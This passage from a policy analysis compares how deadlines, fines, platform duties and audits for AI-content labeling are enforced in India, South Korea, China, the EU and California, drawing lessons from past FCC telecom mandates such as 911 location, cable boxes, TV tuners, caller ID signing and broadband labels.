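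The final text gave platforms "barely 10 (ten) days" to comply (Obhan, 2026). The October draft had warned them that labels were coming, but they couldn't have used it to build what the final text required. They also had to take down unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order, instead of 36. Companies can change software faster than television sets, but they still can't build a system to check uploads in ten days, so platforms either already had one or began out of compliance.

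Social media services with at least five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to verify the answer, and label the post if the user says yes or the check shows that it is. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes the change as an expanded duty to detect such material proactively. India's rule goes further than California's, which will only require platforms to look for marks that others have added, and also further than China's, if Yu's reading of the Chinese measures is right.

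A platform that fails to comply risks losing its safe harbor under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which protects it from liability for what users post as long as it takes due care. If it knowingly lets unlabeled synthetic content through, a person defamed by a deepfake could sue the platform as well as the user who posted it. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, this is a bigger threat than any fixed fine. It is also less certain, because someone has to sue and persuade a court that the platform knew.

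The threat gives platforms more reason to remove posts than to keep them up, because they can lose their protection for leaving up a fake but face almost no consequences for taking down a genuine post. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) reports that Manu Jain, an official of the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, challenged the duty to use automated tools in the Delhi High Court in November 2026. The petition alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, a leading opposition politician, as keywords for blocking posts. That is only an allegation, but a filter for deepfakes of a politician will tend to catch real posts about him too.

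The government's account since February has stressed removal more than labels. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports an official statement in August that described state detection tools and SAHYOG, a portal that sends removal notices to platforms. That month X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an order requiring it to join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The Indian rules have a start date and are backed by a serious threat, but there is no count of labels or outside audit to show their results.

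### South Korea starts without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, a year after the government promulgated it. Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a service uses it and to mark the output as AI-generated. For images, sound or video that people could mistake for real, the notice must be clear to the audience, though artistic works can include it in a way that doesn't spoil them. The duty falls on companies that develop AI or build it into a service, so a filmmaker or YouTuber who only uses an AI tool has no duty under the act.

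Under the act's decree, a company can use a machine-readable mark for ordinary output if it also tells the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made it. This allows a file with no visible label, much as China's Article 9 does. But the audience may never learn that AI made the file, because the act doesn't require social platforms to read the mark.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that doesn't warn users in advance can be fined immediately. A company that warns users but doesn't mark its output is first ordered to correct this, and risks the fine if it ignores the order.

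The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so they could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. It also said it would investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or violations of human rights. It published guidelines on how to label different kinds of output and opened a help desk for companies. Unlike the EU's grace period, the Korean one also covers new products.

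Suspending fines harms the public less than moving the date, because the duty is still binding and companies can't claim that they don't know what the law will say. But because the pause lasts "at least a year," a company deciding in late 2026 whether to pay for better marking has to guess whether the ministry will extend it. That weakens the incentive, as a rumored extension did for carmakers. The fines are so small that a large company's decision probably depends more on its reputation and on what the EU requires of the same product.

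### What the state can do to a platform

| | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text to start date | Nearly six months | Ten days | One year |
| What was left weak | Watermarks and detection | Size of the visible label | Fines |
| Duty on social platforms | Check files, ask users, label | Ask users, verify, label | None in the AI Basic Act |
| Main threat to a company | Loss of its app store listing, orders from the regulator | Liability for users' posts | A correction order, then a small fine |

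China depends most on powers that the EU and California lack. The CAC can require registration before a service opens, order platforms to inspect millions of accounts, and summon a company's managers without going to court. These powers make the deadline credible because the regulator can choose a punishment mild enough to use, and companies know that the regulator has harsher ones. The same powers let the CAC remove speech it dislikes. ChinaTalk observes that AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulate with little trouble, so viewers can't assume that the government enforces the rules evenly.

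India's threat would be hard for California to copy, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for most of what users post, and a state can't remove that protection. The EU has more room to act because its Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, already lists clear marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. South Korea's act gives the ministry no comparable power over platforms, so it is closer to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act than to China's rules.

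China's requirement that app stores ask about AI labels does not depend on any of the CAC's more troubling powers. Apple and Google already review apps before listing them, so asking about AI labels would add little work. By September 2026 the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they had already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). California's rule for sites that host AI models is the most similar, but it depends on what a site already knows, while a Chinese app store has to ask.

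## Which enforcement designs kept pressure on industry

Most of the rules in the telecom and AI cases changed between the first announced deadline and the day companies had to comply. The table lists all eight cases, with a separate row for each of the three Asian countries. Television sets are listed under the digital tuner.

| Case | First date | Date met or now in force | Strictness | Coverage | Enforcer | Main penalty | Result |
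|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless 911 location | October 2001; height, April 2021 | As late as May 2005; height, April 2022 | Looser 150-meter limit, but local measurement | Wider from 2015, when indoor calls counted | FCC | Payments under consent decrees | Much better location; height often unusable |
| Cable boxes | January 2005 | July 2007 | Unchanged | Narrower: waivers for cheap boxes | FCC | Ban on new boxes with built-in security | 55 million cards in leased boxes, 621,400 in retail devices; then repeal |
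| Television tuners | July 2004 to July 2007, by size | July 2004 to March 2007 | Unchanged | Wider: smallest sets added | FCC | $50 to $250 a set | Largest makers not among those penalized |
| Caller ID signing | June 2021 | 2021 to 2023; no date for old networks | Tighter | Wider, except old networks | FCC | Removal from the carrier list | 54.8 percent of sampled calls signed in August 2026 |
| Platforms' voluntary labels | None | None | No standard | Varies by platform | Nobody | None | A third of test posts labeled in 2025, almost half in 2026 |
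| EU marking duty | August 2026 | December 2026 for older systems | Code spares short text | Unchanged after a four-month gap | AI Office, national authorities | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Too early to measure |
| California | January 2026 | August 2026 | Looser: no visible label, outside tools allowed | Wider: no size threshold, platforms from 2027 | Attorney general, cities, counties | $5,000 a day | 7 of 13 companies without a tool in August; no known suit |
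| China | September 2025 | Same | Unchanged | Unchanged | Internet regulator | Orders, app-store checks | 543,000 items removed in one campaign; many clips still unlabeled |
| India | February 2026 | Same | Looser: no 10 percent minimum | No known change | Ministry, courts | Liability for users' posts | No count of labels |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Same | Unchanged | Unchanged | Science ministry | 30 million won, suspended | No fines before 2027 |

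Any two of these rules differ in more than how the government enforced them, so the table can't show which enforcement design works best. Changes in enforcement within a single case are better evidence because the companies and the technology stay the same.

### Stopping the product at the border or the shop

Americans bought nearly 11 million analog televisions in 2006, although digital tuners had been on sale for years. From March 2007 makers could no longer ship analog sets, and none of the biggest makers appear in the FCC's list of tuner cases after that date. Falling tuner prices and a single deadline for every maker made the rule easier to accept. But prices had been falling in 2006 too, and analog sets kept selling, so the ban was probably the main reason cheaper televisions switched to digital tuners.

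The ban on cable boxes with built-in security also had an immediate effect, with 650,000 CableCARDs in leased boxes within three months. But point-of-sale rules control only the device itself. They didn't ensure that cable customers got competent installers or that parents got a V-chip menu they could use.

Image generators aren't physical goods, so the closest equivalents to ports and shops are app stores and the sites where people download models. China has required app stores to check labeling since September 2025, but its regulator still found labeling failures in three ByteDance products in April 2026. One likely reason is that a company can change its app after the store has checked the labeling materials at listing, whereas a television keeps the tuner it was sold with.

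### Cutting a company off the network

When the FCC takes a phone carrier off its robocall list, other carriers have to stop accepting its calls. Most of the removals so far came in August 2025, and the list has since grown back. In the year after those removals, the share of signed calls in the TransNexus sample rose by 16 percentage points. The removals probably explain only part of that rise, because a new rule on certificates also took effect and the sample grew.

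Disconnection is a credible threat against a small carrier because few people notice. Enforcing the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for driver's licenses, would have been far more noticeable. The law required federal agencies to reject cards that didn't meet the standards, which would have meant turning travelers away at airports because their state was late. Sylvester (2024) notes that agencies were not due to start rejecting cards until May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline.

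Regulators can cut off AI companies in this way, but not AI files. A phone network could in principle refuse every unsigned internet call, and the FCC proposed something close to that in May 2026. A social platform can't refuse every unmarked photograph, because nearly all genuine photographs are unmarked too. Regulators therefore have to apply the control where people get the tool, as California's rule for model-hosting sites will. That rule starts in January 2027 and applies only to models that a site knows don't mark their output.

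### Milestones with one company's name on them

The 2003 decrees on 911 set the number of cell sites Cingular and T-Mobile had to equip, a deadline for each step and a payment for each missed deadline. This made delays harder to excuse, but the carriers might have built at about the same pace without the decrees, since location equipment was already on the market and suppliers were competing for the business. The 2021 decrees on height data were weaker, with one flat payment of $100,000 per carrier, but they got data to dispatchers within days.

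Government agencies miss deadlines too. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015) found that between 1995 and 2014, US agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress and met fewer than half, but met nearly 80 percent of those set by courts. Atherley argues that the rates differ because someone can enforce a court order, whereas often nobody has standing to sue over a missed statutory deadline, and Congress can only pass another law. In one case, an environmental group, WildEarth Guardians, sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over endangered species that the agency agreed to a work plan with it.

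The 80 percent may partly reflect easier deadlines in the decrees. Courts tend to set a date after the work is under way and the agency has told them what it can manage. Carriers that negotiate their own milestones can likewise pick ones they expect to reach.

### Whether dates in statutes speed anyone up

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, observed that legal deadlines for agency action were extremely common but little studied. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites their finding that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late on significant rules. Wu also cites a government audit that found the EPA had missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act.

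An agency that misses its deadline may still move faster than it would have without one. In a letter about the White House's review of regulations, O'Connell and Gersen compared how long agencies took to turn a proposed rule into a final one.

| Rules | With a deadline from Congress or a court | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1983–2008 | 437.3 days | 454.5 days |
| Significant, 1995–2008 | 487.3 days | 508.0 days |
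| Routine, 1995–2008 | 310.8 days | 395.1 days |

Significant rules with deadlines took about 4 percent less time than those without, and routine rules with deadlines took about 21 percent less. The true effect could be larger if Congress sets deadlines for the rules that agencies find hardest, or smaller if it sets them for rules that agencies already wanted to write. Atherley also cites studies that link deadlines to poorer analysis and more mistakes in implementation.

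Deadlines seem to help most when the agency wants them. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, recalls in Jamison's collection *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) that the FCC asked Congress to put deadlines in the 1996 Act. The chairman's office could then insist that the other commissioners vote. Hundt's staff announced a sequence for about four dozen rulemakings, and the FCC finished everything the Act required by May 1997, which Hundt thinks was two or three years sooner than the industry expected. Hundt is assessing his own tenure, but the dates are easy to check.

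After the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the Dodd-Frank Act required financial regulators to write more than 400 rules within a year, and Wu reports that they had written only 224 by May 2023. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that unrealistic deadlines lead to hasty rules or missed deadlines. It prefers lawsuits to "hammers", which bring a proposed rule into force automatically when the agency is late.

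AI labeling laws need deadlines for regulators as well as for companies. The European Commission published its guidelines on marking only days before the duty began, and it faced no penalty for the delay. A legislature could count the companies' deadline from the day the guidance appears, much as the 911 rules counted a carrier's six months from the dispatch center's request. But an agency could then delay the whole rule by delaying its guidance, so this would work only if someone could hold the agency to its own deadline.

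### Sixty days without a detection tool

Suppose a detection tool costs $400,000 to build and $10,000 a month to run, and a company launches it 60 days late. The company doesn't save $400,000, because it still has to build the tool. It saves two months of running costs, or $20,000, and about $5,000 in interest if money costs it 8 percent a year. In the condition p × F > C, where p is the chance of paying a penalty, F the penalty and C the cost of complying on time, C is therefore about $25,000. (These costs are invented for illustration.)

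In California, the fine for going 60 days without the required tool is $300,000 if a court treats the lapse as a single continuing violation. The FCC collected $100,000 each from AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon over height data in 2021, and the same amount from DISH in 2024. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million. The breaches differ, but one can compare the amounts by multiplying each by the chance of having to pay it.

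| Chance of paying | California, $300,000 | FCC settlement, $100,000 | EU ceiling, €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $3,000 | $1,000 | €150,000 |
| 10 percent | $30,000 | $10,000 | €1.5 million |
| 50 percent | $150,000 | $50,000 | €7.5 million |

With C at $25,000, California's fine is large enough to make the company comply on time once the chance of paying it exceeds about 8 percent. That threshold is 25 percent for the FCC settlement and about 0.17 percent for the EU's maximum fine.

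A company pays a penalty for a missing tool only if someone notices and someone acts. Noticing is easy, and Indicator and WITNESS identified seven companies without a tool in the first month. If a company is 90 percent sure that someone will notice but thinks prosecutors pursue one such case in twenty, its chance of paying is 4.5 percent, and being late is the cheaper choice in California. The state's prosecutors could change that calculation for every other company by bringing one or two cases. Private plaintiffs can't, because the act gives them no right to sue, as Morgan Lewis notes. In *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected that covering more companies might bring more cases, but did not estimate how many.

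The table overstates the EU's advantage, because €15 million is a maximum and a first fine for a missing tool would surely be much lower. If the AI Office typically imposed 2 percent of the maximum, the fine would be about the same as California's. Turnover-based fines matter most for the largest companies, on which flat-rate fines have little effect.

A daily fine has the advantage of growing for as long as a company delays compliance. Each carrier that settled in 2021 paid $100,000 and got an extra year, which works out to $274 a day, about an eighteenth of California's rate. The telecom record is not a good test of daily fines because the FCC mostly charged by the set, the milestone or the settlement. The AI cases aren't a good test yet either, because nobody appears to have paid a daily or turnover-based fine over labeling.

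The indirect evidence is that Anthropic put text watermarks on models going back to Claude Opus 3 by the EU's December deadline. The 3 percent ceiling on fines may have contributed, but so may reputation and the code's promise of lighter supervision. For images and audio, the EU's pressure is even harder to separate from California's, because a company can reuse most of what it builds for one law to comply with the other. The three chairs of the EU code's marking group also credit the state's law with "an instrumental role" in their negotiations, in a statement on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

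SB 1000 made compliance more likely in California without changing the fine. A company can now link to someone else's detection tool instead of building its own. If that reduces what the company saves by delaying compliance for 60 days to $1,000, a 1-in-300 chance of being fined is enough to remove the incentive to delay. However, an outside tool may read only standard metadata and miss the company's own watermark.

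### Rewards for signing up

Wu's main proposal is that courts reward agencies that finish their rules on time by reviewing those rules less strictly. This would suit an agency that is short of resources and broadly agrees with Congress. It would be much less suitable for an agency that wants the law to fail, because that agency would then face weaker oversight. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code of practice can expect the AI Office to focus on whether they follow the code.

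Wu's distinction fits the companies too. Adding marks costs an AI company little, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the providers' section. The reward didn't persuade everyone, though. Adobe, the leading promoter of Content Credentials, was not on the list of signatories in November, and neither were Midjourney and xAI. The large companies that signed were mostly marking their images already, so their signatures may reflect existing willingness more than any effect of the code.

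Cable companies were reluctant, and negotiating the details of card-ready televisions gave them a chance to hold the product back. Wireless carriers were less reluctant but not fully willing. When they abandoned the hotspot database central to their own 2015 plan, they still had to meet the height standard the FCC had set as an alternative. The EU's code has a weaker fallback. A signatory that leaves must still meet the Act's requirement that marks be robust, but only "as far as this is technically feasible".

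### Tests that the industry doesn't run

Outsiders could dispute the accuracy of height data for 911 calls in 2018, when suppliers' test results were public, but not in 2022, when the carriers asked to keep theirs confidential. The industry ran the tests in both years, so the difference was whether the results were published.

Journalists have done most of the outside testing of AI labels. Four of the five platforms did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first. The first audit may have embarrassed them into improving, but binding laws were also approaching, and the second audit used different AI tools.

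California has now passed two general laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that they make California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework for independent verification organizations. SB 1119, also new, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a harmed child or the child's parents sue. The AI Transparency Act has no audit duty, which is a pity because marks are much easier to audit than child safety. A tester can make a hundred images, compress and crop them, and run the company's own detector on each version. The auditors' independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, as it did with the carriers' height tests.

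### Relief that ends on a calendar date

The EU's grace period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026, the date set by law. Most small phone carriers lost their extension for signing calls on the date the FCC first set, and one group lost it a year early. Extensions that last until a condition is met have been much harder to end. Carriers that can't get a signing credential and those with equipment too old to carry a signature still had extensions in December 2025. South Korea's pause on fines will last "at least a year" and also has no fixed end date.

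Difficulty is a fair explanation for the open-ended relief regulators gave old phone networks, where no cheap fix existed. It doesn't explain the credential extension, which the FCC's staff kept for years after concluding that the main problem was solved.

Calendar deadlines can also be postponed. The FCC postponed the ban on integrated cable boxes twice, each time to another firm date. The switch to digital television slipped by only 115 days, while wireless companies were waiting for airwaves they had already paid for. In AI labeling, companies that have already put marks on everything have the most to lose from another extension. That gives them a commercial reason to oppose one, though they may not lobby against it.

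### Price labels for broadband

The FCC's broadband labels are a useful check here because they needed no new technology, since every internet provider already knows its own prices and speeds. In 2021 Congress ordered providers to show them to shoppers on a standard label, and the FCC wrote the rules in November 2022. According to the FCC's *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026), large providers had to comply by April 10, 2024 and smaller ones by October 10. Every provider also had to post a machine-readable version of each label in a spreadsheet file by the October date.

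Researchers at York University and Michigan State University checked 35 providers' broadband labels. Only 16 had put the label where customers choose a plan, as the rule required, and the average score was 5.2 out of 10. The 15 large companies averaged 5.8 and the eight small ones 3.75, so low scores weren't limited to small firms. Community Networks' *Broadband 'Nutrition Labels'*, which reports the study, says that regulators never meaningfully intervened. It comes from a group that campaigns for local broadband and strongly opposes the current FCC, but the scores are the researchers'.

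Consumer Reports found that only 30 percent of people who had shopped for a plan since the labels began remembered seeing one. About three-quarters of those found it helpful, or roughly 22 percent of these shoppers. That is better than the V-chip's 7 percent of parents, but every customer is supposed to see the label.

In July 2026 the FCC cut the rule back. Sales staff may now summarize a label over the phone, which is sensible because a table read aloud is hard to follow. Providers may also replace an itemized list of certain fees with one "up to" figure. The digital rights group Public Knowledge objected that there is no "principled limit" on how providers could bundle these fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14*. The FCC also dropped the machine-readable files, 21 months after they became compulsory. An industry group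 had called them "unduly burdensome", though they were only spreadsheets. Two months after the FCC's changes, California did the opposite with its AI act, dropping the visible label and keeping the machine-readable mark.

Most of the changes needed approval from the White House budget office before they could take legal effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Eases Broadband Label Rules* (2026) told providers it was at least possible that the FCC would not investigate those that relied on the changes before then. A company that reads this has little reason to spend money complying with the old rule in the meantime.

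A change of administration explains much of the retreat, because the FCC of 2026 was looking for rules to delete. The rule also had weak defenders. Consumer groups objected, but shoppers who never see a price label don't know to complain, and the same is true of viewers who never see an AI label. A dispatcher, by contrast, notices when a caller's location is missing.

### How far the telecom comparison goes

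One objection to comparing telecom with AI labeling is that regulators have less control over AI companies. Telecom companies need the FCC's permission for much of what they do, and they own towers and wires that can't leave the country. AI tools come from companies all over the world, some of them tiny, and people can download a model and run it where regulators can't see it. Television owners also had no reason to remove the digital tuner, whereas people who make fake videos have a strong reason to strip the mark, and Chinese sellers charge as little as $1.40 to do it. The standards are also less mature. The California legislature found in SB 1000 that "AI provenance technology is still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative*.

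However, AI companies can comply far faster and more cheaply than phone companies could. T-Mobile's decree gave it 19 months to equip 8,000 cell sites, and handset-based carriers had to wait for customers to buy new phones. Anthropic needed about four months to extend its text watermark to many older models. The cable industry's switch to separate security cost at least $825 million by the lowest estimate, while a generator can write standard metadata into a file for almost nothing. On this view, the kind of delay that handsets needed is hard to justify for images, but may still be reasonable for text, because nobody has a text mark that reliably survives rewriting.

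A company can switch off the mark on its AI content as quickly as it switched it on, so AI services need repeated checks, whereas inspecting a television model once was enough. This favors daily fines and outside testing over approval at the point of sale.

Telecom also has scattered and dishonest companies, so the objection based on them is weaker than it looks. The robocall list has more than 11,000 filings, many from small resellers and some from companies that seem to help scammers. Caller ID signing is therefore a better guide to AI labeling than television tuners are. Five years after its deadline, the largest carriers sign most of their calls to one another, but about 45 percent of calls in the TransNexus sample still arrive unsigned. The AI equivalent would be reliable marks from a dozen big companies and patchy ones from everybody else.

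Former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler draws lessons for AI from the 1996 Act in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He argues that technology moves too fast for lawmakers to write technical specifics. He says they should instead regulate how powerful companies behave at the chokepoints they control, first by making access open and fair, and then by auditing what the companies do with it. Wheeler's main concern is competition, but his advice also applies to labeling AI content. A platform that strips metadata is a chokepoint, and a fact-checker can't test a watermark without access to the detector.

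Some of the rules the FCC enforced best were very specific, such as requiring a tuner in every TV set or locating a 911 caller's height to within 3 meters, because anyone could prove a breach. The EU's AI labeling rules are worded more generally, so they will stay current longer but be harder to enforce. California tries to make its rules both lasting and enforceable by requiring platforms to read marks that follow an established standards body's specifications, which the body can update without a new law.

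In the 1990s European officials and others wanted the FCC to impose the European mobile phone standard, GSM. The FCC let rival standards compete instead, and Hundt thinks the result was better and cheaper service. But competing standards complicated the 911 rules, because different networks needed different location systems, and the FCC ended up with a separate schedule for each big carrier. AI marks are similarly fragmented, with two metadata formats in use and a separate watermark detector for almost every company. Competition may produce better watermarks, but until the detectors work together, a platform or fact-checker has to try them one by one.

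Hundt regrets that the 1996 Act shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post, and wants Congress to create an Artificial Intelligence Commission modeled partly on the FCC. Wheeler also wants an independent expert agency. Jamison, the economist who edited the collection, thinks such an agency would write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry, and that the 1996 Act did the most good where it removed barriers. The tuner mandate supports Hundt, but the CableCARD supports Jamison, since the rule failed to free viewers from renting a box and streaming apps later did.

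AI labeling offers another argument for an agency, one that neither of them makes. California's attorney general can sue under the AI Transparency Act but can't grant a waiver, set milestones for a company that needs more time, or update a technical requirement. Any adjustment has to go through the legislature and usually covers everyone. The act has needed a new statute in each of the two years since it passed. An agency could have given one struggling company extra time and held the rest to the deadline. But it would also have been a permanent target for lobbyists, whom Hundt blames for the slowness of commissions like the FCC.
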